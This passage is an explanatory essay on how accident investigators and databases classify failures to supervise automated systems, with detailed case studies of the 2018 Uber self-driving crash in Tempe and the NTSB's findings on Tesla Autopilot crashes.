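# Human Error or Oversight Failure? How Failures to Supervise Automation Are Recorded

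## What does it mean to supervise automation, and to code a failure?

Automated systems fly aircraft, run power stations and steer cars, often while a person watches and is supposed to step in when the machine goes wrong. Sometimes the person does not step in. Whoever records the event, perhaps an accident investigator or an annotator at a public database, has to decide what kind of failure it was. They can record it as human error, naming the person's act or omission as the cause, as a technical failure, or as an oversight failure. An oversight failure is a failure of the arrangement by which people should detect and correct a machine's mistakes. This covers the arrangement's design, staffing and tools as well as the supervisor's conduct.

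In an invented case, a pharmacy warehouse has a robot that fills bottles with tablets. A technician watches it on a camera feed and can stop the line with a button. The robot mistakes one round white tablet for another and puts the wrong drug into forty bottles. The technician, who also answers the warehouse telephone, misses the error, and a patient falls ill. Weeks later, a clerk at an incident registry who has never seen the warehouse has to choose one of three entries from a menu marked "cause".

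Human error, technical failure and oversight failure all fit the facts, but the clerk's choice affects what happens next. If the clerk picks human error, the obvious remedy is to retrain, warn or replace the technician. If the clerk picks technical failure, engineers will work on the recognition software or add a second check on each tablet. If the clerk picks oversight failure, managers will be asked why the person watching the line also had to answer the telephone, whether the camera picture was sharp enough to show the imprint on a tablet, and whether anyone had ever slipped in a wrong tablet to see how often technicians caught it.

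### Supervisory control

Engineers call the technician's kind of work supervisory control. The term is closely associated with Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who chaired a workshop on the subject for the US National Research Council in 1983. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

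In the strict sense of the term, the person gives the computer only general authority, and the computer closes a control loop by sensing its surroundings, acting on them and correcting itself according to the result. A looser sense also covers a computer that condenses data for a display, or turns a command into detailed movements without immediate feedback. The supervisor may be unable to tell which kind of machine they have, because they see and act only through the computer. The pharmacy technician is in the same position, since she knows only what the camera feed shows her about the tablets.

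The simplest example in the workshop report is an elevator operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button while the automatic doors are closing. In more complex systems, the supervisor repeatedly plans the work, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result. A later piece from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) adds diagnosing problems as a separate function. This addition is useful because a person who notices something odd on a screen still has to work out what it means before they can respond.

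One person doesn't have to do all of this. In the warehouse, engineers and managers planned the work and instructed the robot months earlier, and any learning will happen in an office. For the technician, as for someone sitting in a car that steers itself, supervisory control means only monitoring the machine while it performs the task and intervening when needed.

Supervising automation is different from doing the task or approving each step of it. According to a text from Taylor & Francis, Sheridan and a co-author proposed a ten-level scale of automation in 1978, running from fully manual to fully automatic work. For coding a failure, the most important difference between levels is what happens when the person does nothing. If a pharmacist fills bottles by hand and stops paying attention, no bottles get filled. If a robot proposes each bottle and waits for a technician to press a key, inattention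 halts the line. If the robot carries on unless somebody stops it, inattention lets the wrong tablets through.

The evidence also differs, because a technician who approved the wrong tablet left a keystroke in a log, while one who failed to stop the robot left no record. To call that inaction an error, an investigator has to establish what she could have seen and when, and how long she had to respond.

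Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that a person supervising a complex, partly autonomous system cannot be aware of every event and may be unable to weigh every relevant factor, even with all the information to hand. Ideally, they write, the system would supply the information that a decision needs and no more, present it in the most understandable form, alert the supervisor to conditions such as failures, and suggest courses of action or lay out the likely results of each. Providing all of this is the designer's job. These views are expert opinion from a two-day meeting of nine specialists, not experimental findings, and in the same report they acknowledge that researchers knew little about how errors arise between person and computer. Still, as early as 1984, specialists in the field treated competent supervision as partly dependent on the equipment.

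### Partial driving automation and the safety operator

Cars have brought supervisory control to people who were not hired to do it. The usual scale for driving automation is in SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a chart from the engineering body that sets many vehicle standards.

| Level | What the system does | What the person in the driver's seat must do |
|---|---|---|
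| 0 | Gives warnings and momentary assistance | Drive, and supervise constantly |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Drive, and supervise constantly |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Drive, and supervise constantly |
| 3 | Drives under limited conditions | Drive when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions | No duty to take over while the system drives |
| 5 | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | No duty to take over while the system drives |

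SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the full standard behind the chart, calls Level 2 "partial driving automation." By SAE's definition, a driver using it is still driving, even with both feet off the pedals. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, also tells the public that a Level 2 driver is fully responsible for driving the vehicle. FAME's *Driver support feature*, an entry in a European glossary that follows the SAE wording, states more exactly that the feature performs part of the driving task, while the driver performs the rest and supervises the feature.

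The driver of such a car therefore has two jobs, and the car's level determines in advance who is responsible for a miss. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a newsletter article, argues that a Level 2 system is distinguished by the manufacturer's statement that a human supervisor is responsible for safety. An advanced version may turn at intersections and stop for red lights, much as a robotaxi does, and still be Level 2 because of that statement. The article adds that, in practice, people often presume the supervisor is responsible for any crash. If this is right, a recorder who writes "driver error" after a Level 2 crash may be repeating how the manufacturer assigned duties and adding little about how the crash happened.

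A safety operator, by contrast, is employed to sit in a test vehicle, typically a prototype of a Level 4 system, and take over when the automated system fails. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) sets out what this industry group thinks the job requires. The group issued it in November 2019, twenty months after an Uber test vehicle with a safety operator aboard killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

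Under this guidance, a candidate needs at least three years' driving experience, a record with no serious violations in the past three years, a drug test and an interview about their attitude to safety. Training moves from the classroom to a closed course, where instructors introduce faults so that the trainee has to take over. The consortium recommends at least two people in the vehicle during early testing. As a baseline, operators take a fifteen-minute break every two hours. They may not use personal electronic devices, and the company should monitor their attention with live alerts or by reviewing trip data afterwards.

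Compliance is voluntary, though SAE International (2020) later incorporated the material into its own recommended practice for road testing. The consortium expressly excludes Levels 1 and 2. A person who buys a Level 2 car has an ordinary licence and an owner's manual. Nobody screens her for the right mindset or assigns a colleague to ride with her, and she decides when to take breaks.

A missed hazard is also a different kind of failure in each role. The Level 2 driver still performs part of the driving task, so if the car runs into a stopped truck, a recorder can correctly say, under the official definitions, that she failed to drive. In a Level 4 prototype, the system under test performs the whole driving task. If the car runs into the truck, the system failed at that task and the operator failed to catch the failure.

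### Two senses of "oversight"

"Oversight" can mean the act of watching, as when a technician looks at a camera feed. It can also mean the arrangements that an organisation or a regulator makes for that watching: who does it, for how long, with what display and training, and who checks that it works. The consortium's guidance covers both. It describes the operator as the person who provides oversight aboard the vehicle, but most of it covers the responsibilities of the company to that operator, whom the company also oversees. It also advises US states with concerns about test drivers to ask companies for a summary of their training, which gives states a way to oversee the companies.

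Poor working arrangements can cause poor supervision. Suppose the warehouse camera cannot resolve the imprint on a tablet. Then no technician could have caught the robot's mistake, however closely she watched, and a record of "human error" would be false. Suppose instead that the picture is clear but the telephone rings every few minutes. The technician missed something visible, but the managers made it likely that she would. In a third case, the picture is clear and someone else answers the telephone, but the technician misses the mistake because she is asleep.

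Anyone who records an "oversight failure" has to point to a particular provision that was missing or did not work, and say why it was reasonable to expect it. Otherwise the finding means nothing, because one can always imagine a further safeguard, such as a second technician or an alarm to wake the first. Published guidance helps because it gives an outsider something to compare the arrangements with. The finding does not excuse the supervisor, whose conduct is one part of the arrangement.

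### Cause, contributing factor, fault and liability

Recording "human error" as a cause does not mean that anyone deserves blame, although many readers will take it that way. Aviation investigators have tried for decades to keep cause and blame separate. *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), published by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines causes as actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident. Contributing factors are those that, if absent, would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. Neither implies fault or legal liability, and the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents.

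Under ICAO's definition, a factor contributed to an accident if its absence would have made the accident less likely or the harm milder. Suppose technicians with no other duties catch nine in ten runs of wrong tablets, and technicians who also answer the telephone catch six in ten. Answering the telephone raises the chance that a bad run gets past the technician from 10 per cent to 40 per cent, so it is a contributing factor, even though most technicians who answer the telephone would still have caught the mistake. Many factors will pass this test. ICAO defines a cause only as something that "led to" the accident, so the investigator has to judge which of these factors count as causes.

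Fault is a finding that someone's conduct fell short of a duty. If the warehouse manager had read three complaints about the telephone and ignored them, she may be at fault. The robot's misreading of the tablet is a cause, but it may be nobody's fault. Liability is a legal consequence, and a party can be liable without having personally done anything wrong, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence.

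In the United States, the law keeps accident investigation partly separate from the courts. The National Transportation Safety Board (2022), or NTSB, investigates to determine "one or more probable causes" of an accident, not to settle rights, liabilities or blame. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of a board report on an accident in a civil action for damages arising from that accident. However, eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, in the online edition of US federal regulations, distinguishes the report that contains the board's probable cause from the investigators' factual reports, which litigants may use. A jury in a damages case can therefore learn what the investigators found about a driver's telephone, but not what the board concluded from it. The statutory bar applies to civil actions and does not mention criminal trials.

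Some people in aviation think the word "cause" is harmful however it is defined. IFALPA's *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports* (2023), a position paper from the international federation of airline pilots' associations, calls for investigators to write only of contributing factors, because the word "cause" tends to oversimplify. Pilots have an interest in this change, since such findings often name them, but their complaint is fair about any form with room for only one cause. An ICAO meeting in 2008 instead recommended that the list of causes include both immediate and deeper systemic ones.

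### One label or several

The registry clerk used single-label coding, in which an annotator gives each incident exactly one code from a fixed list of categories, called a code set. Under multi-label coding, the clerk could choose as many codes as apply. With three codes, single-label coding allows three possible records, while multi-label coding allows seven if the clerk has to choose at least one.

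The rule has a large effect on totals. Imagine a hundred incidents like the one in the warehouse. In all of them the machine erred and the supervisor missed it, and in sixty the investigators also found a specific defect in the arrangements for supervision. Clerks who could choose only one label per incident might record 70 human errors, 25 technical failures and 5 oversight failures. Someone reading the annual summary would conclude that arrangements for supervision account for a twentieth of the problem. For the same incidents, clerks who could tick everything that applied would record 100 human errors, 100 technical failures and 60 oversight failures.

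If a database allows only one label per incident, each incident coded as "oversight failure" is one fewer counted as a human error or technical failure, and the annotator has to decide which description to give up. Multi-label coding avoids this choice, but annotators may tick every box to be safe, two annotators have more ways to disagree about the same incident, and the labels do not show which factor mattered most.

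The NTSB's reports avoid some of this by using two ranks, probable cause and contributing factor, and allowing more than one entry. In the warehouse case, an investigator could list the robot's misreading and the technician's missed catch as the probable cause, and the telephone as a contributing factor. A colleague could accept all three entries but think the telephone should be listed under probable cause.

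## What went wrong in Tempe, and who was held responsible?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo SUV was driving itself, with Rafaela Vasquez, 44, behind the wheel as its safety operator. In *The Wild, Wild West*, a study of self-driving tests in Arizona, law student DeArman calls Herzberg the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving vehicle.

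The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account of the crash. Investigators had the vehicle's sensor logs, video of the road and of Vasquez, and records from her phone. They also interviewed her and examined how Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, ran its tests.

### The last six seconds

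The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes on a route Uber had mapped in advance. It was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit, or roughly 65 feet (20 metres) per second. In the table below, the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds come from the NTSB. The others are estimates, calculated by multiplying each interval by the recorded speed.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to go | What the software did | What Vasquez did |
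|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 375 ft (114 m) | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 350 ft (107 m) | Detected her by radar and classed her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | 325 ft (99 m) | Reclassed her as "other", standing still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 | 265 ft (81 m) | Reclassed her as a vehicle, standing still | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | 243 ft (74 m) | Predicted that this "vehicle" would travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
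| 3.8 to 2.7 | 235 to 170 ft (72 to 52 m) | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | 165 ft (50 m) | Reclassed her as a bicycle, standing still | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | 90 ft (27 m) | Reclassed her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | 73 ft (22 m) | Reclassed her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking | Still looking down |
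| 1.0 | 60 ft (18 m) | Continued to suppress braking | Looked up at about this time |
| 0.2 | 12 ft (4 m) | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 1 ft (0.3 m) | Disengaged when Vasquez took the wheel | Steered left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

The sensors detected Herzberg more than four seconds before the software treated her as a danger. Most of the delay came from the way the software predicted movement. It classified each object and assigned most classes a likely goal. For example, it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It combined this goal with the object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history, but discarded that history whenever the object's class changed. So although Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, the software repeatedly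 treated her as a new object that was standing still. When her class stayed the same long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the car's, out of its way.

Uber's engineers also had not programmed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted that Herzberg would cross if it had steadily tracked her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

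The second part of the failure was a delay in emergency braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity, or for braking that built up faster than a set limit. When the software detected one, it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or while the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during that second. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which could make the car swerve or brake violently and unnecessarily.

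After that second, the software would brake to its limit if that would prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

The effect of these limits can be roughly estimated, because a car's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was doing 43.2 mph and had about 73 feet left. At 0.71 g it needed about 87 feet to stop, so the software could not avoid the crash under Uber's limits. But Tempe police found that this vehicle could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which shortens the stopping distance to about 68 feet. That margin is too small to rely on, because brakes take time to build up force. If that took 0.3 seconds, full braking from that point would have cut the impact speed to about 20 mph.

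Vasquez had looked away for about five seconds, while the car travelled more than 300 feet. She spent nearly eleven minutes of the trip, or 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue one lap earlier.

The safety driver could have seen Herzberg. Investigators found that nothing blocked her view and that the streetlights made the road much brighter than it looks in the dashboard video. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same vehicle could make out a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph in a planned test, so this is a generous estimate of how far away a driver would notice a pedestrian at 45 mph.

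The NTSB did not assume that an attentive driver would have seen Herzberg as early as the radar did. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was still coming out of a bend, where drivers tend to watch their own lane. It reached the straight at 3.9 seconds, when Herzberg was just entering the lane to its left. Investigators calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. If anything, this estimate is cautious, because a full stop from 44 mph takes about 70 feet, which would leave a driver roughly 2.7 seconds to see Herzberg and brake.

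The software failed, and Vasquez did not catch the failure in time. The remaining question is what Uber had done to make her likely to catch it.

### How Uber arranged the supervision

When Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The other sat alongside with a laptop and recorded anything unusual, a job called event tagging. Vasquez began her training as a tagger.

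In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs. It had put a tablet in each car that made tagging quicker, and it told the NTSB that using one operator allowed it to run more cars. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), an account of the crash and its aftermath, some employees heard that the technology had improved and others that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles. Uber says cost was not a factor. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told the magazine that companies typically use a lone operator only with more mature software, and that colleagues in his department were "very uneasy" about the change.

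The lone operator had to watch the road and the system, hold her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and tag events on the tablet, which meant looking away from the road. Uber had also removed the second operator, who might have spotted Herzberg or, just by being there, kept the driver off her phone. Two operators whom Uber fired for taking photographs on duty told Wired they would not have done it with a colleague in the car. Both had an obvious interest in saying so, but the NTSB also thought a second person's presence would have reminded the driver of her duties.

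Uber had also removed a mechanical safeguard. The Volvo came from the factory with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians, but these switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands.

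Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle, with its own system switched on and the driver doing nothing. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo has an interest in this result, and its engineers assumed perfectly working sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber also solved the technical obstacles. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its own radars to another frequency and left Volvo's system on.

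Uber trained its operators more thoroughly than it monitored them. New operators had at least three weeks of training, including written and driving tests. On a closed course, they faced motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians, some of them jaywalking. The training therefore covered a hazard that Uber's software was not designed to account for. Operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely.

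Uber banned phone use while operating a vehicle and treated a violation as grounds for dismissal. A poster in the Tempe garage showed a driver looking at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait". The NTSB says operators in the industry usually sign a phone policy separately, but Uber's policy was part of a larger booklet and its operators did not sign it separately.

Enforcement was weak, even though each car had a camera pointed at the operator that could have shown the company who was looking at a phone. Managers said they made random spot checks, but Uber could not document how often because it kept records only when a check found an infraction. It conceded that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators using phones, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because it checked so little, the number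 of other operators who used phones is unknown.

Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched a video of Vasquez at work before the crash. No colleague had reported her, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Another supervisor told Wired that the company did not watch operators live because managers did not want them to feel spied on.

The job itself made lapses more likely. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times. On the night of the crash, the car prompted her to take over once, for a few seconds, more than 19 minutes before it hit Herzberg. The NTSB linked her distraction to automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less closely when it has usually worked well, and cited research on the effect in fields from air traffic control to shipping.

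Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck programme, emailed executives and lawyers to warn that some operators seemed poorly trained and that, during February, the fleet had suffered damage about once every two days. He wanted Uber to go back to two operators per car.

Uber had nobody whose sole job was to assess such risks. It had no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no background in safety management.

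SAE guidelines on road testing published in 2015 already covered the training and oversight of operators, although the industry guidance that recommended two people in early test cars appeared only after the 2018 crash. Uber's own practice is a better benchmark for what could have been expected, because the company already had the missing provisions or had recently given them up. It had used two operators until a few months before the crash, had installed the cameras, and had written the phone rule.

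### How the NTSB ranked the causes

The NTSB adopted its report on 19 November 2019. It placed one failure at the first rank and five at the second, in this order:

| Rank | What the NTSB named | Whose failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | Failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because of visual distraction by a personal phone throughout the trip | Vasquez |
| Contributing | Inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks | Uber |
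| Contributing | Ineffective oversight of vehicle operators | Uber |
| Contributing | Lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with operators' automation complacency | Uber |
| Further contributing | Crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired | Herzberg |
| Further contributing | Insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing | Arizona Department of Transportation |

The NTSB attributed all three of Uber's failures to an "inadequate safety culture". It therefore named an oversight failure, in almost those words, but placed it below the operator's inattention.

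The 19 findings in the same report have a different balance. Only two are about what Vasquez did: an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen it, and prolonged distraction led her to miss Herzberg. Eleven concern Uber's technology and management, including the improvements it made afterwards. Three concern federal and state regulation, and one concerns Herzberg's crossing. In the other two, the investigators ruled out explanations such as fatigue and found that the emergency services responded well. The count shows where the investigators found most of what they wanted to explain, but it doesn't measure how important each finding is.

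The NTSB also attributed Vasquez's conduct partly to Uber's, concluding that the company's safety culture created conditions that contributed "specifically to the vehicle operator's extended distraction". The sequence runs from weak management, to an unwatched operator with a phone, to a missed pedestrian, and the NTSB named the last of these as the probable cause.

None of the six recommendations directly addresses Vasquez's conduct. In two, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require developers to submit safety assessments and to evaluate those assessments. Two to Arizona and one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators were about requiring developers to apply before testing and having experts review the applications. In the last, the NTSB recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system. In letters sent with the recommendations, the NTSB (2019) identified Uber's safety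 culture and the need for rules on public testing as the two safety issues in the case. This focus on institutions is weaker evidence about causes than it may seem, because the NTSB addresses recommendations to bodies that can prevent the next accident, and there would have been little point in writing to one former employee.

Sumwalt (2019), the NTSB's chairman, repeated the probable cause in *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his prepared testimony for a Senate hearing held the day after the agency adopted the report. He then discussed Uber's management and said the agency was still worried about the safety culture of other developers.

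The report does not explain why it ranks Vasquez's failure first. The reason may be that her failure came closest in time to the crash, or that the evidence for it was strong, since investigators could show that she had a clear view and enough time to react. Asking whether the crash would have happened without a given factor does not settle the order, because an attentive operator would probably have prevented it, and Volvo's simulation indicated that the emergency braking Uber had switched off would have prevented it too.

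The NTSB did not list the software's failure to recognise Herzberg as the probable cause or a contributing factor. It reasoned that a system under development will fail, and that the danger depends on the safeguards around it. It therefore treated the misclassification as a risk that Uber had not managed, and the suppressed braking as a design choice that made testing more dangerous. This reasoning makes sense for a prototype, but it gives an odd result when someone codes the crash from the causal statement alone. Someone who reads only the probable cause will record "human error", and someone who also reads the contributing factors can add "oversight failure", but they would find grounds for "technical failure" only in the findings. Annotators for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms that includes this crash, have had to make the same kind of choice about how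 to classify it.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, agreed with the report but added a statement blaming automation complacency both for Vasquez's attention to her phone and for Uber's decision to drop the second operator. He thought managers had made that decision because the tests were going so well. He also rejected the word "accident" because he thought everything about the crash was predictable except its time and place.

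Arizona's place at the bottom of the list reflects how little the state had required of Uber. Companies testing with a person on board did not have to submit an application. California required a permit, and when Uber refused to get one in December 2016, the state revoked its cars' registrations. Wired recounts that Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed the company within hours. DeArman's study of the case centres on this relationship, weighing the responsibilities of Uber and the governor, and recommends that the legislature create a task force able to regulate the industry. Eight days after the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's testing in the state. As of the NTSB's report, other companies could still test there as Uber had.

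### The police, the prosecutors and the plea

The police and prosecutors had to decide whether someone had committed a crime. Within hours of the crash, an officer at the scene told Vasquez that there was "a hypothetical possibility that it could go criminal", but that he did not expect it to. He had already read Vasquez her rights, and she kept talking to him.

In a June 2018 report, Tempe police concluded that the crash would have been "entirely avoidable" if Vasquez had been watching the road. They had obtained records showing that her account was streaming *The Voice*, a television talent show, during the trip. Their conclusion agrees with the NTSB's finding about an attentive operator. But the crash could equally be called avoidable if other people had made different decisions, including the decision to disable Volvo's emergency braking.

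Prosecutors in Yavapai County decided whether to charge Uber, because the local office in Maricopa County had a conflict of interest from working with Uber on a road safety campaign. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Her letter did not explain the reasoning. She sent the question of Vasquez's liability back to Maricopa County and advised the police to get expert analysis of what Vasquez could have seen that night. Her decision about Uber came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on the company's safety culture.

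Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms within two weeks of the crash. Because of that settlement and the decision not to prosecute Uber, no court examined the company's conduct at trial.

In August 2020, a grand jury in Maricopa County indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty. In Arizona, the charge requires proof that the defendant caused a death through criminal negligence, which means failing to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The failure must be a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take, so a momentary lapse of attention would not normally be enough.

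The prosecution argued that Vasquez's inattention was more than a momentary lapse. Her job was to watch the road, and she was trained to do it. She knew that Uber banned phones, and Arizona law forbids drivers to watch a television image. According to the NTSB, the streaming began at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, and continued until after the crash. That timing weakens the argument that a dull drive gradually wore down her attention, though 73 earlier laps may have persuaded her that it was safe to put the show on. She was not tired, and the officer who examined her saw no sign of drink or drugs. She had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same road less than half an hour earlier. The NTSB called her conduct a clear example of deliberate distraction.

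Her lawyers disputed what she was looking at. They said that she was reading work messages on a company phone and only listening to *The Voice*, which was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber shared the blame. The published evidence does not rule out that she was only listening to the programme. Streaming records show that it was playing, but not whether anyone was watching. The cabin camera recorded the direction of her eyes but not the place where she had put a phone, so investigators inferred what she saw there.

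Vasquez's earlier account makes the claim harder to accept. She told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and her company phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Her inaccurate statement came after a traumatic event and may not have been a lie, but it gives a court reason to doubt her later account.

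If the lawyers were right that she was reading work messages, her eyes were still off the road for the same five seconds, but the responsibility may not have been hers alone. Watching television would have meant breaking her employer's rule for her own amusement. But Uber may have tolerated or even expected operators to read work messages, whatever its written policy said, in which case her distraction was partly a defect in how Uber organised the job.

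The evidence for Uber's share of the blame was stronger. Uber had put Vasquez alone in the car, switched off the emergency braking and designed the software to rely on her in an emergency without alerting her to it. It had cameras that could have caught her habit, but it rarely checked the recordings. The prosecution could accept all of this and still point out that many operators worked under the same arrangements, and that an employer's failings do not excuse a gross failing by an employee. The defence could use the same facts to question how far her conduct departed from what a reasonable person would do in that seat, given that Uber had already caught 18 others on their phones.

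No jury decided between these accounts, because Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She is the only person convicted over Herzberg's death. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Recklessness is more culpable than the negligence required for negligent homicide, because a reckless person knows of the risk and disregards it. But endangerment does not require proof that the defendant caused a death, so Vasquez's conviction did not establish what caused Herzberg's death.

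## Did investigators blame the drivers in the Tesla Autopilot crashes?

Unlike Vasquez, who was paid to watch a prototype, the drivers in the Tesla crashes were driving their own cars to work or to their next job. All were using Autopilot, Tesla's name for a group of driver assistance features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed, or a set gap behind a slower vehicle, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Together they provide partial driving automation (Level 2).

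The NTSB investigated four of these crashes, which happened between May 2016 and March 2019. In each case, it included the driver's inattention or distraction in the probable cause, alongside other factors. The causal findings below come from *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the NTSB's report on the Mountain View crash, which also covers its findings on the other three.

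| Crash | What the system did | What the driver did | Probable cause | Contributing factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 (driver killed) | Did not identify a truck turning across the road; hit it at 74 mph without warning or braking | Did not brake or steer | Truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation | Autopilot's design, which permitted prolonged disengagement and use against Tesla's guidance |
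| Culver City, California, January 2018 (no injuries) | Sped up towards a parked fire truck when the vehicle ahead changed lanes; warned half a second before impact; hit it at 31 mph | Did not brake or steer | Driver's lack of response due to inattention and overreliance; Autopilot's design, which permitted him to disengage; his use of it against Tesla's guidance | None listed |
| Mountain View, California, March 2018 (driver killed) | Steered out of its lane and sped up; hit a damaged crash barrier at 71 mph without warning or braking | Did not brake or steer; was probably distracted by a phone game | Autopilot steering off the lane due to system limitations; driver's lack of response due to distraction and overreliance | Ineffective monitoring of the driver's engagement; for the severity of his injuries, the damaged barrier, which state agencies had failed to report or repair in time |
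| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 (driver killed) | Did not classify a crossing truck as a hazard; hit it at about 69 mph without warning or braking | Did not brake or steer | Truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance | Autopilot's design, which permitted disengagement; Tesla's failure to limit where it worked; NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking for such limits |

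The Mountain View crash is the only one of the four in which the software steered the car into danger. About 5.9 seconds before impact, the car was following another vehicle at about 65 mph when Autosteer turned it left into the paved triangle between the highway and an exit lane. Two seconds later, the cruise control stopped detecting a vehicle ahead and began accelerating towards the driver's set speed of 75 mph. Tesla's engineers thought the software had briefly lost its estimate of the lane or had picked up a stronger line on the left. The painted lines were worn and the sun was low, but investigators who drove the same stretch could see the lines.

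### Did Tesla's design come to count for more?

The NTSB's findings about Autopilot shifted back and forth. In September 2017, it listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor in the Williston crash. Two years later, it included the design in the probable cause of the Culver City crash. In early 2020, it listed weak driver monitoring as a contributing factor in the Mountain View and Delray Beach crashes, rather than as part of the probable cause.

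Some of this shift probably reflects whether someone else had also made a mistake. In Williston and Delray Beach, a truck driver pulled across the Tesla's path, and investigators named the two drivers' combined failures as the probable cause. In Culver City, the fire truck was parked with its lights flashing at the scene of an earlier collision, and only the Tesla driver had done anything wrong on the road.

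Williston and Delray Beach make a better comparison, because the crashes were nearly identical. In each, a Tesla on a divided Florida highway drove under the side of a truck without braking. Both findings list Tesla's design as a contributing factor, but the second is worded more harshly. In 2017 the NTSB wrote that the design contributed to the driver's overreliance, while in 2020 it wrote that the design contributed to the crash. It also cited Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and NHTSA's failure to check for such restrictions. The NTSB had recommended both measures between the two crashes, so by 2019 Tesla and NHTSA had specific measures they could have adopted but had not.

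The NTSB also put a software failure first in the probable cause of the Mountain View crash, unlike in its causal statement on Tempe, which left out the software's failure to recognise Herzberg. It probably did so because Autosteer did something wrong at Mountain View, whereas in the other three Tesla crashes the software failed to react to an object it was not designed to detect reliably. The NTSB treated those failures as known limits that the driver had to cover.

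Summaries could easily leave out Tesla's part. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, headlined its notice of the Williston finding *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* (2017). The workplace safety magazine ISHN left out "lack of safeguards" in its headline, *Driver errors, overreliance on automation, led to fatal Tesla crash* (2017). Good Morning America reported that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, had criticized the lack of safeguards, saying, "The system gave far too much leeway to the driver to divert his attention."

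### A hand on the wheel

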